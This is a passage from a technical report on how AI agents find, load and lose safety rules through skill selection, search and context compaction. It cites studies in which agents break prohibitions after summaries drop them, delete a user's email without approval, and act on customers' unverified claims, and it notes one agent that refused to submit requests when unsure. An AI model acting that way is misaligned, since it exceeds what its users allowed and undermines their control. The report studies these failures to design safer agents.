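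Models also pick the right skills less often when they have to do the task too. Telling agents to think about skills before starting raised the share opened to only 44.6%. In their first response, these agents named 39.9% of the needed skills, but the same models named 70.6% when they only had to select skills. Some agents also didn't carry out their plans. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three named skills, but it opened only one of them and failed the task.

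A separate selection call avoids much of this interference. A model first chose up to five skills from the list of needed skills and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and the working agent saw only the chosen skills. The agent then opened 62.0% of the needed skills, compared with 27.4% when it saw the whole list. The selecting model had chosen 73.9% of the needed skills, so the agent failed to open some that it was shown. Software that routes safety rules can prevent this by putting the full text of each selected rule into the agent's context. The extra call took a median of 19 seconds with the long list, but it saved far more tokens than it used because the working agent no longer had 1,000 descriptions in its context at every step.

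A selector that runs only at the start could still miss the contract rule on the Hartley request, so the benefit of a separate call depends on rerunning it when new facts arrive.

### One skill that agents ignored

An agent can fail to invoke a skill even when it doesn't have to choose from a long list. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published by the software company Vercel in January 2026, tested ways of giving coding agents the documentation for Next.js 16, a web framework with functions too new to be in the models' training data. Without the documentation, agents passed 53% of the tests. When Vercel supplied it as a skill, agents did not invoke the skill in 56% of cases, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. When Vercel told agents to explore the project and then invoke the skill, they did so more than 95% of the time, and the pass rate rose to 79%. The pass rate was 100%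 when Vercel put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that is always in context.

The always-on version held only an index of about 8 kilobytes, and the agent still opened individual documentation files as needed. The agent no longer had to decide whether to consult the documentation at all. But Vercel also added a line telling the agent to prefer the documentation to its own knowledge, so the jump from 79% to 100% doesn't isolate the effect of constant visibility. Failure to invoke the skill doesn't explain everything either, since agents invoked it in 44% of cases and the overall pass rate still didn't improve. Vercel was testing documentation for its own framework, and the article promotes a command that installs the index.

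The wording of the instruction also mattered. Agents told that they "MUST invoke the skill" read the documentation first and then overlooked parts of the project, such as a configuration file that needed changing. Agents told to look at the project first did better. A designer who uses a forceful instruction to make agents consult a safety rule should test the instruction's exact wording.

### Why Workday found the opposite

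In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the software company Workday took a more favourable view of progressive disclosure, in which a model sees short descriptions of the skills and then loads one. They compared it with loading every skill in full. With 50 skills, three small Qwen models retrieved the right one in 13% to 40% of runs when all the full texts were in context, and in 64% to 72% with progressive disclosure. With 100 skills, the full texts overflowed the 32,000-token context window and every run failed, while progressive disclosure succeeded in 79% to 100% of runs. In one comparison, with 20 skills, Qwen3-8B did worse with progressive disclosure (38%) than with every skill loaded in full (68%).

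Much of the disagreement comes from the different baselines. Vercel compared an optional skill with a compact index, while Workday compared short descriptions with a context full of mostly irrelevant text. Workday's models also had up to 100 skills, compared with one for Vercel's agents, so progressive disclosure could remove more irrelevant text.

The tasks also differed in whether the model had to load a skill, which matters more for safety rules. Workday hid a random code in each skill and asked the model to return the code for a subject such as travel. The prompt told the model to name a skill to load, and it couldn't answer without loading one. Vercel's agents could write plausible code without loading a skill, and often did. A prohibition resembles Vercel's case because the office agent can send the email whether or not it has read the rule. Workday's results therefore show how well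 small models choose a skill when they have to load one, which is easier than also recognizing that they need one.

*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of library size when agents answered questions about books. OpenAI's Codex gained nothing from a prepared index of a single book, since it already searched the raw text well. With twenty books, it scored 0.46 on open questions with the indexes and 0.26 without them. A second level of routing, in which a top-level guide directed the agent to a separate skill for each chapter, never helped. In one set-up it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 91% to 64%. Sorting 200 rules into a hierarchy of categories might likewise make a router less accurate.

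Workday's crashes at 100 skills are weak evidence about the office agent, whose 200 rules fit easily into current context windows. The Qwen models also made wrong choices at 20 and 50 skills, well before the window was full. Those errors are a better reason for caution, though larger models may make fewer of them.

### Letting the agent search for help

Ye and colleagues propose hiding the list from the agent. In their system, SkillBrowser, the agent receives one permanent instruction on how to search a library of 26,262 skills. When it decides it needs help, it describes the missing ability, and the software loads the five best matches.

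The usual alternative is to search once using the user's original request, which often fails because a request describes the problem and not the method. When Ye and colleagues' search tool was used this way in a library of just 16 skills, it returned only 32% of the needed skills in its top five results for logic questions and for a set of mathematics problems. The models recognised almost all of those skills when they saw the descriptions. On ToolQA, a set of tasks requiring several tool calls, searching the full library with the original request found none of the needed skills. Queries that agents wrote during the task found them in 34% to 88% of runs, depending on the model.

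But the agent has to recognise that it needs help. On ToolQA, GLM-5.1 found the right skill every time it searched, but it searched in only 34% of runs. On four other sets of tasks, Ye and colleagues looked at the questions that each model got wrong unaided but right with the correct skill. GPT-5.4-mini loaded any skill for only 30% of these questions, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for 34%. On the logic questions alone, both rates were about 4%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models tending not to ask for help with problems that look like ordinary reasoning. Emailing a file to Dana also looks ordinary, so an agent that has to search for its prohibitions is likely to miss many of them.

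Loading search results every time avoids this failure but makes models less accurate on questions they could already answer. Accuracy on those questions was 97.9% when the agent decided whether to search and 93.2% when the software always loaded five skills. A designer could reasonably accept a 4.7-point drop to keep a safety-critical rule in the model's context, but not to deliver formatting advice.

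### Parlant: making the selector answer questions

Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-service agents, also selects rules in a separate call, but uses a more careful procedure. It stores rules as guidelines of the form "when X, then Y". Before each reply, a model scores every guideline from 1 to 10 for how strongly it applies, and the software activates those that score 6 or more. Unlike IBM's selector, this model receives the entire conversation, the agent's profile and a glossary. As in IBM's design, selection runs again after tool calls.

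Parlant also has to decide whether a guideline still applies after the agent has followed it. An agent taking a pizza order should mention a special offer once, but a ban on recommending pineapple lasts for the whole order. Parlant instructs the selector to treat prohibitions as generally continuous and keep them active while their condition holds. If the selector misread the contract rule as a one-time instruction, it might drop the rule after the agent withheld one contract, and the agent could then send the next one.

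To reduce such errors, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, replaced free reasoning with a form that the model fills in for each guideline. The model copies out the guideline's condition and explains whether it holds. It then copies out the action, considers whether the agent has already carried it out and whether it is continuous, and finally gives a score. The idea is that models recall text near the end of their context best, so copying out the guideline just before judging it should make the model less likely to overlook it.

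The developers compared three versions of Parlant, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One answered directly, one reasoned freely first, and one filled in the form. They ran 87 scenarios five times each. In 22 scenarios they tested only guideline selection, and a run passed only if the selected set was exactly right. The other 65 covered selection, tool use and the final reply together.

| Runs passed | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Form |
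|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline selection only | 70.4% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Whole process | 85.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| All scenarios | 81.5% | 86.1% | 90.2% |

Either kind of reasoning made selection much more accurate. The form beat free reasoning by about 3 percentage points, or roughly four runs out of 110, which is too little to show which is better, though the form used 29% fewer output tokens. Even the best version chose a wrong set of guidelines in nearly one run in six. Choosing an extra guideline also counted as a failure, so this is not the rate at which it missed guidelines. The scores are a poor guide to what Parlant would achieve today because the scenarios came from the developers' own test suite and GPT-4o is now an old model.

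Parlant's restrictions on tools may protect against misses better than the form does. Every tool is attached to at least one guideline, and the agent can use the tool only while one of those guidelines is active. If the designer attached the email tool only to a guideline containing the contract rule, a miss would leave the agent unable to send email. The employee would complain that the email wasn't sent, and someone would learn of the fault before any contract had left the company.

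### How much newer models have improved

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a January 2026 paper, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini selected skills with above 90% accuracy from libraries of up to 20 skills but only about 20% accuracy from a library of 200. This result may overstate the risk for an agent with 200 rules, because those models are out of date and the open models that Liu and colleagues tested did far better with 1,000 irrelevant skills when selection was their only task.

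*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 opened the right skill in 94% to 97% of runs. MiniMax-M3 did so in 83%, and four other models did so in 32% to 45%. In Codex, those four rose to between 65% and 71%, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 97% to 84%. Changing the software that presents the skills can therefore affect recall as much as changing the model.

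Even the best of these rates would be poor for a safety-critical rule. If the office agent missed the contract rule as often as GPT-5.5 missed skills in Claude Code, it would act without the rule in about 3 of every 100 cases where the rule applied. The tests didn't include long lists either. Han and colleagues also varied the library from 1 skill to 30 and found that most of the decline came between 1 and 10. Agents mostly failed by not opening any skill, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. The models that used skills best also tended to open skills that didn't apply, but for a short safety rule that is a much less serious mistake than missing one that does.

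A rate measured on one kind of work may not hold on another. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, a September 2026 study of security checks on blockchain programs, gave agents 83 skills. In Codex, GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never opened any. In Han and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had opened the right skill 65% of the time, also in Codex.

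In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have registered a plan to test newer models on a larger scale, with 20,400 runs of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four coding agents. They will vary the wording of requests and skill descriptions, add instructions that discourage the use of skills, and lengthen the list to as many as 140 skills. Poor descriptions are a realistic concern, since they cite a survey in which 26.4% of skills sampled from public code repositories had no description.

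Before the main runs, each skill must go 60 attempts in Claude Code without a miss. That is a sensible entry test for a study of coding skills, but a safety-critical rule that passed it could still have a miss rate of almost 5%. Most of the later comparisons use 10 runs per condition, so if the baseline is perfect, they can detect a drop in the opening rate to 80% but not to 90%. The tests of whether agents open the right skill use skills that match work the user has asked for, so they will not measure how often an agent opens a rule that tells it not to do what the user wants.

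## How often search fails to find the rule

A company with thousands of policy documents can't list them all in an agent's context, even as short descriptions, so it usually relies on search. The agent then sees only the few documents that score highest against the query and misses any applicable rule that scores low.

### From a request to a ranking

Suppose an employee tells the office agent, "Send the draft to Maria." The draft is a supply contract and Maria works for the supplier, so the rule "Do not send contracts outside the company" applies.

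Keyword search scores each rule by the words it shares with the request. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for the length of the text. In a simplified version, each shared word is worth ln(200/n), where n is the number of the company's 200 rules that contain it. If 40 rules contain "send" and 8 contain "draft", then "send" is worth 1.6 and "draft" is worth 3.2. "The" appears in nearly every rule and is worth almost nothing, and "Maria" appears in none. The contract rule therefore scores about 1.6. Every rule that mentions drafts scores at least 3.2, including one that only requires a version number on them. The contract rule ranks ninth at best, so the agent won't see it if the software returns only the top five.

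Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes embeddings for all the rules in advance and for each request as it arrives, then returns the rules whose embeddings are closest to the request's. This helps when the employee writes "agreement" instead of "contract", but not much when the request says "the draft", which could be a speech or a price list. The embedding model isn't given the file or any information about Maria's employer, so rules about drafts and email greetings may well be closer to the request than the relevant ones.

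Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the request and a candidate rule together and scores their fit. It might recognise that a draft could be a contract. But to save time, it usually reads only the top 50 or 100 results of the first search, so it can't restore a rule that ranked lower. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) shows how much can depend on that first search. In its tests of searching for research papers, the top 100 results contained 70% of the papers the agents needed. Agents that could run further searches recovered almost none of the rest, and their final top 20 left out about half of the needed papers that the first search had found.

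### When more rules apply than the software returns

Engineers call the number of search results k. If eight rules govern an email and k is five, the agent won't see three of them even if the search ranks the rules perfectly.

*CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) measured how k, the number of passages retrieved, affects a software search for the evidence needed to write each section of a data-sharing agreement. Ordinary embedding search found 26% of the relevant passages with k = 3, 54% with k = 6 and 87% with k = 9. About half of the results were relevant at each k, which implies roughly six relevant passages per section. Even a perfect search with k = 3 could therefore have found only about half of them. The percentages are also somewhat too high, because people judged only the passages that at least one of two search methods had ranked in its top 20.

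Raising k adds few tokens when rules are short. The office agent's rules average about 200 tokens, so going from 5 results to 20 adds about 3,000 tokens. Even 20 results may not include the contract rule, which ties with most of the other rules that mention sending.

Even with a higher k, a search can return five passages about one obligation and none about another. Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding terms for the agreement's mandatory clauses to each query. With k = 6, this raised recall from 54% to 60%. In finance, however, the expanded queries found less direct evidence for those clauses than the ordinary queries did.

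### Facts that the query leaves out

In Maria's case, the relevant facts are in the file and the company directory. If the agent checked both and then searched for "email supply contract to outside recipient", the contract rule would probably be the top result. The timing of the search can therefore matter as much as the ranking method. In Ye and colleagues' tests of SkillBrowser, for example, queries that agents wrote during a task found many skills that a search with the original request had missed.

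An agent sometimes needs a different procedure partway through a task. *τ-knowledge* (2026), a paper from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, describes thousands of runs in a simulated bank. The weakest agents searched only at the start, while the strongest searched again when the conversation changed, such as when a customer mentioned a medical emergency and a different internal procedure might apply.

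Poor queries can account for a large share of an agent's errors. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined six agents that answer questions by searching repeatedly. For five of them, 52% to 64% of wrong answers came from runs in which the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. The paper attributes these failures to the queries because all six agents used the same embedding model. The shared model is a reason to attribute differences between the agents to their queries, but a better search system might still have helped all six.

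An agent also has little reason to search for a rule it doesn't suspect exists. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) points out that an agent that controls its own searches doesn't know what the library contains. It proposes letting the agent inspect titles and summaries before opening documents. This helps an agent that is unsure where to look, but not one that sees no need to search.

### Prohibitions, exceptions and cross-references

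Embedding models often place a sentence close to its opposite, since the two share a subject and most of their words. This is harmless when the agent needs any rule about sending contracts, because a search for "send" also finds "do not send". But the search can miss a prohibition when it returns only a few rules and several permissions also match. Suppose the company also has the rules "Send contracts to outside counsel for review" and "Send the signed contract to the client within two days". A request to send a contract resembles these at least as closely as it resembles the prohibition, so with a low k, the agent might see only the permissions.

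There is little evidence on how often search fails to find safety rules. In Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein's airline test, search found the governing rule more often when the right decision was to refuse than when it was not, so prohibitions aren't always the hardest rules to find. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) describes an add-on that trains embedding search to separate a statement from its reversal. The add-on needs about 300 constructed examples for each subject area, and the paper notes that it might fail on multi-paragraph text, which would include many company policies.

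Search can also fail when one rule depends on another. The company's glossary might define "contract" to include letters of intent, but a search about a letter of intent may return neither the glossary nor the contract rule. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the study that introduced the simulated bank, gives an example in which a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order of the two requests matters. An agent that retrieves only the basic steps for each request can follow both sets of steps correctly and still get the wrong result. To prevent this, the designer can store linked rules together or have the software load every document that a retrieved rule cites.

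### How much a single vector can represent

An embedding has a fixed length, often between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, and it has to work for every request that anyone might make. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how long it must be if search is to be able to return any possible set of k documents from a library of n. They require every correct document to score at least 2γ higher than every wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two different sets of documents then need query vectors that are at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit into a space of d dimensions, where d is the length of the vector. This gives

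C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

For 200 rules and k = 5, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula requires at least 10 dimensions. Real systems need more than this minimum, but the office agent is still far from the limit. When the researchers adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, the trend suggested that 1,024 dimensions could represent every pair of documents in a library of about 4 million. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) also cites tests on 26 tasks in which randomly deleting up to half of an embedding's numbers reduced performance by less than 10%.

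Embedding models can miss correct documents even in small libraries. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from short documents that list what a person likes, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents. In a library of 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the correct ones in their top 100. In a library of 46, the best model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two, and no model found them all even in its top 20. Yet embeddings with 12 dimensions are enough to represent every correct answer in the smaller library.

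The models therefore have enough capacity but fail to learn to use it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) compares what vectors could achieve with what trained models do achieve, and finds a large gap. On BRIGHT, a test of searches that require reasoning, two models reached about 96% and 98% recall on their training queries, but this didn't carry over to new queries. A company that trains its embedding model on its own rules should test it on requests outside the training set.

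Multi-vector search, which keeps several vectors for each text instead of one, does much better. After training on LIMIT, one such model reached 99.8% recall on unseen questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some collections, single vectors must be exponentially longer than multi-vector representations to do the same job. On a test they based on these collections, training improved multi-vector models substantially and single-vector models only slightly.

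Keyword search scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because each question repeats a word from the right documents. When the researchers replaced the words in the small library with synonyms, the keyword search score fell by more than 89%, while the score for Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39%. A router that combines the two methods has some protection against the weaknesses of each. A language model that reads every document can avoid both sets of weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents in full.

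The low scores on LIMIT show that a model with good results on standard search tests can fail on questions that look easy. They don't predict how often a router would miss the contract rule, because nearly every pair of LIMIT's 46 documents answers some question, while a company's rules tend to apply in more regular groups.

### Healthcare agents and a handbook of 1,290 documents

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the relevant policies agents opened. In a simulated health system, agents requested insurers' approval for treatments, reviewed such requests for an insurer, and enrolled patients in care programmes. They had a handbook of 1,290 documents, which they could open directly or search by keyword. In 6,750 trials with 30 combinations of model and agent software, they opened on average 29.3% of the policies that the correct procedure required. The best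 combination completed 28.0% of the tasks, while a healthcare worker completed 13 of the 15 they tried.

That average combines very different results. The published figures imply that agents opened about 64% of the required policies in the care programmes, 22% in insurers' reviews and less than 2% in approval requests. The last figure is probably too low, because the answer key for approval requests uses codes that agents rarely repeat word for word. However, a policy counts as opened even if it was no longer in context when the agent acted.

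Reading rates also differed between types of failure, partly because some types were more common in kinds of work where measured reading was low. The last column estimates this effect by giving each failed trial the average reading rate of failed trials in the same kind of work.

| Type of failure | Required policies opened | Expected from the mix of work |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a fact or result | 66.4% | 50% |
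| Made a wrong clinical or procedural judgement | 44.0% | 38% |
| Left out a required step | 24.9% | 26% |
| Timed out, looped or refused to act | 22.6% | 26% |
| Misread a policy | 18.5% | 18% |
| Made a faulty tool call | 14.0% | 26% |
| Stopped because of an outside software fault | 12.7% | 26% |

The mix of tasks explains almost all of the 18.5%, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign that agents misread policies they had barely looked at. Nearly half of these failures occurred in approval requests, where measured reading was close to zero in successful trials too. Faulty tool calls and software faults may themselves have reduced reading, because a trial that ends early leaves less time for it.

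Within each kind of work, agents read more in successful trials than in failed ones. In the care programmes, they opened 82.3% of the required policies in successful trials and 62.9% in failed ones. The combinations that read more also tended to complete more tasks. But a more capable model may be better at both finding policies and applying them, so this doesn't show that opening another policy would have made a failed trial succeed.

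Experiments that remove policies give better evidence of cause. When Chen and colleagues removed the handbook's procedures for each kind of work, GPT-5.5's success rate in insurers' reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. But missing rules can also raise a success rate. In approval requests, the agent did slightly better with neither the procedures nor the medical library than with only one of them. With only one, it checked exhaustively and refused to submit when it was unsure, whereas with neither it submitted and the scorer accepted the result.

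### What remains after the right documents arrive

The simulated bank allows a more direct comparison, because Shi and colleagues tested agents both with search and with the required documents already in context. The bank has 698 documents and 97 tasks, and each task needs 18.6 documents on average. Keyword and embedding searches return ten documents at a time, so a typical task needs at least two searches. An agent passes only if it leaves the bank's database in the correct state.

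GPT-5.2 had the best score with search, 25.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score with the documents supplied, 39.7%. Because these scores come from different models, the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on other models in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. The table compares each model's score with search to its own score with the documents supplied. The search scores are from each model's best search method in Shi and colleagues' tests and from the only search method in Lim and colleagues' tests.

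| Model | Tested by | Passed with documents supplied | Passed with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 32.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Shi and colleagues | 39.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Lim and colleagues | 46.2% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Lim and colleagues | 52.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lim and colleagues | 25.0% | 6.2% |

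GPT-5.2 failed two thirds of the tasks when given the right documents, and only 7 percentage points more when it had to search for them. DeepSeek-v4-Flash failed 47% with the documents and a further 38% when it had to search. Better search would therefore help DeepSeek-v4-Flash much more than GPT-5.2, but neither would become reliable. Lim and colleagues ran each task once and used a single small embedding model for search, so stronger search software might have narrowed the gaps between the two conditions. Supplying the documents also spares the agent irrelevant search results, so the gaps include some distraction as well as missed documents.

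The agent's skill at writing queries made a large difference. With the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the required documents and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off retrieved 28%. Changing k, switching embedding models or adding a reranker did not significantly improve results, and some of these changes made them worse. Putting the whole library in context did even worse, scoring about 12% at best.

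Agents also misused what they found. Shi and colleagues attribute about 14.5% of failures to products and policies that affect one another, and about 4% to agents that took the customer's word for something they should have checked. In one task, the system showed that a dispute was still under review, but many agents paid out the credit after the customer claimed that the bank had approved it. An office agent would make the same mistake if it had the contract rule in context but accepted an employee's assurance that Maria is a colleague.

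Scores have risen since the test appeared in March 2026. Sierra reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 but targeted them better. GPT-5.5 passed all four attempts on only 20.6% of tasks. At the start of December 2026, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, placed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The two organisations ran their tests separately, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Neither reports how these models score when the documents are supplied, so it's unclear how much of the progress comes from better searching.

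None of these scores measures how often agents miss a prohibition. Many of the bank's tools are named only in its policy documents, and the names end in random digits, so an agent that misses the document usually can't take the action. The office agent, however, can send its email whether or not it finds the contract rule. Its designers could copy the bank by naming the email tool only in the document that contains that rule, so that a failed search would block the email, as in Parlant.

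## Rules that disappear during a task, and what the agent does without them

A rule the router has loaded can be gone by the time the agent acts. For example, the office agent might receive the contract rule for a question about the Barlow contract, then lose it when the software shortens the conversation before the Hartley request.

Engineers call this shortening compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software usually starts it when the context window is 90% to 95% full. The software asks a model, often the one that runs the agent, to summarize the history. It then discards the history and starts a new context from the summary. Some products instead delete the oldest messages or clear the results of old tool calls.

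Compaction is therefore a second routing decision, because a model chooses which earlier text the agent will still have. The first router at least compares rules with the request, while the summarizing model is mainly instructed to keep the task going. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a standard Anthropic prompt that instructs the model to provide anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The agent can finish most of its work without the contract rule, so by that standard the rule isn't worth keeping. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that summaries tend to describe what the agent has done and still has to do, whereas many safety rules describe what it must not do.

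### The same request before and after a summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how agents behave after such a loss. Each test session began with a rule, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that the agent could fulfill only by breaking the rule. In one of the nine tasks, the rule forbade email to anyone outside the company. The final request included all the information the agent needed, so an agent that declined did so because of the rule or its training. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address. Seven models did each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

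No model broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When Chen never gave them the rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs. Rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek did the forbidden thing more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs, or 59%) than when it never had the rule (10 of 27, or 37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look routine, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

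Chen also had a model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary lost it. These counts include runs where the agent read hostile text, which can also cause a summary to lose a rule. A further experiment on GLM-5.1 rules out session length as the explanation. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompacted context. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary without it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

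The 30% figure depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke the rules in 28% of runs.

A reported incident in February 2026 prompted Wang and colleagues to run a similar test on an agent that managed an inbox. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had told the open-source assistant OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's email. In the experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails to delete but not act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions.

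The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the last message, so they aren't fully independent. Still, 37% is very close to Chen's figure.

Putting a rule back after compaction may not undo all the damage. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email. An agent given both that summary and the repeated instruction has conflicting descriptions of its task.

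### Swapping the model that writes the summary

GLM-5.1 appeared to be the safest agent in Chen's main test mostly because of the summaries it wrote. Chen had each of three models write summaries for all three, using the five company-specific rules. The agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs with GLM's summaries, 47% to 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's. GLM itself broke them in 53% of runs when it was given DeepSeek's summaries.

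With the same DeepSeek summarizer, the DeepSeek agent broke the rules nearly three times as often as the Claude agent, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent is too strong. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but a gap of 60 points is hard to attribute to chance. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries has changed one of its routers and needs to test it again, even if the change seems routine.

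### Where the software keeps the rule

A designer can control where a rule sits in the context more easily than what a summarizing model keeps. Chen gave three models the same company rules in four different places. When the rules were in the system prompt, compaction didn't increase violations, because the software keeps the system prompt and summarizes only what follows it. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message, 45 points when they were in the agent's stored memory, and 33 points when they were in a tool result.

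This gives IBM's guidelines an advantage over skills, because the guidelines go into the system prompt. A skill's text normally reaches the agent as the result of opening a file, so a summary can drop it like any other old tool result unless the software treats it specially.

Santos-Grueiro found the same pattern by replaying records of agent sessions from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and OpenHands, a coding agent. The records contained about 2,000 points at which an agent called its model or took an action. Santos-Grueiro placed a rule either in protected text or in an ordinary message near the start, then varied how much other material competed for the available space.

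The protected rule survived at every level of other material tested. When the rule was in an ordinary message, its survival depended on the software. AutoGen's token-limited setting kept it in 15% of cases when the other material was enough to fill half the space, and never when there was enough to fill three quarters. OpenHands always kept the rule until the other material filled the space, and then always lost it. One OpenHands setting deleted the rule, and another weakened it in a summary.

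The original sessions were nowhere near full. The other material never took up more than 4% of the space in the AutoGen records or 11% in the OpenHands ones. The replay therefore shows what these programs do when space runs short, but not how often that happens to agents at work. The low usage also means that a company could run a large set of ordinary test tasks without ever triggering compaction.

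Some software keeps the oldest and newest messages in a conversation and deletes the middle. In Chen's test, no agent broke a rule under this method, compared with 38% when the software kept only the newest messages. But Chen had put the rule in the oldest message. A router loads rules throughout a session, and this method would delete a rule loaded halfway through.

These problems also occur in the frameworks that companies build on. When Chen ran DeepSeek with the standard summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, the model broke the rules in 19 of 20 runs. With an AutoGen setting that keeps only recent messages, it broke them in all 20.

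### How many rules survive long sessions

Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks. Their agents worked in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message set three rules: no copying the original, no internet use, and an original implementation. The instructions for writing summaries included a request for constraints that should persist.

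Even so, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average. An average of 1.9 rules were missing by the tenth compaction and 2.7 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is lost doesn't come back. Chen saw the same accumulation, with violations rising from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may well leave out even fewer. But task scores, the usual measure of an agent's success, don't show when rules have been lost. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks whether the software compacted their context often or rarely, because they could reread the files they had written.

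Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions in which users steered a coding agent as it worked. Of the 269 instructions still in force when compaction happened, the next summary left out 19%, or 24.5% according to a second judging model. Summaries left out 6% of descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions on how to work, and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch or change. The contract rule is a limit of this kind, so the 19% average understates how likely it is to be left out.

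Wang and colleagues report far heavier losses. They planted instructions in long sessions, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Part of the gap arises because planted instructions have little to do with the text around them. But even with 126 instructions that were already part of real coding tasks, the best summarizer kept only 28.6%. Much of the rest of the gap may come from the summarizing model, since Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models, while the recorded user sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

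Rewording an instruction helps only a little. In one set-up, starting it with "This is an important constraint" raised the rate at which it survived summarization from 24% to 38%. OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a section for constraints, kept more instructions than Anthropic's general prompt in research sessions and sessions with many tool calls, but slightly fewer in long chats. Session length matters more. Survival reached about 90% in 10,000-token sessions with many tool calls, but the same model with OpenClaw's prompt kept about 36% of instructions at 100,000 tokens.

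### Tests in which the missing rule hardly mattered

Agents don't always break a rule they have lost. Salle and colleagues checked whether their coding agents broke each of the three rules between one compaction and the next, excluding runs in which the agent had already broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the latest summary had left it out, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

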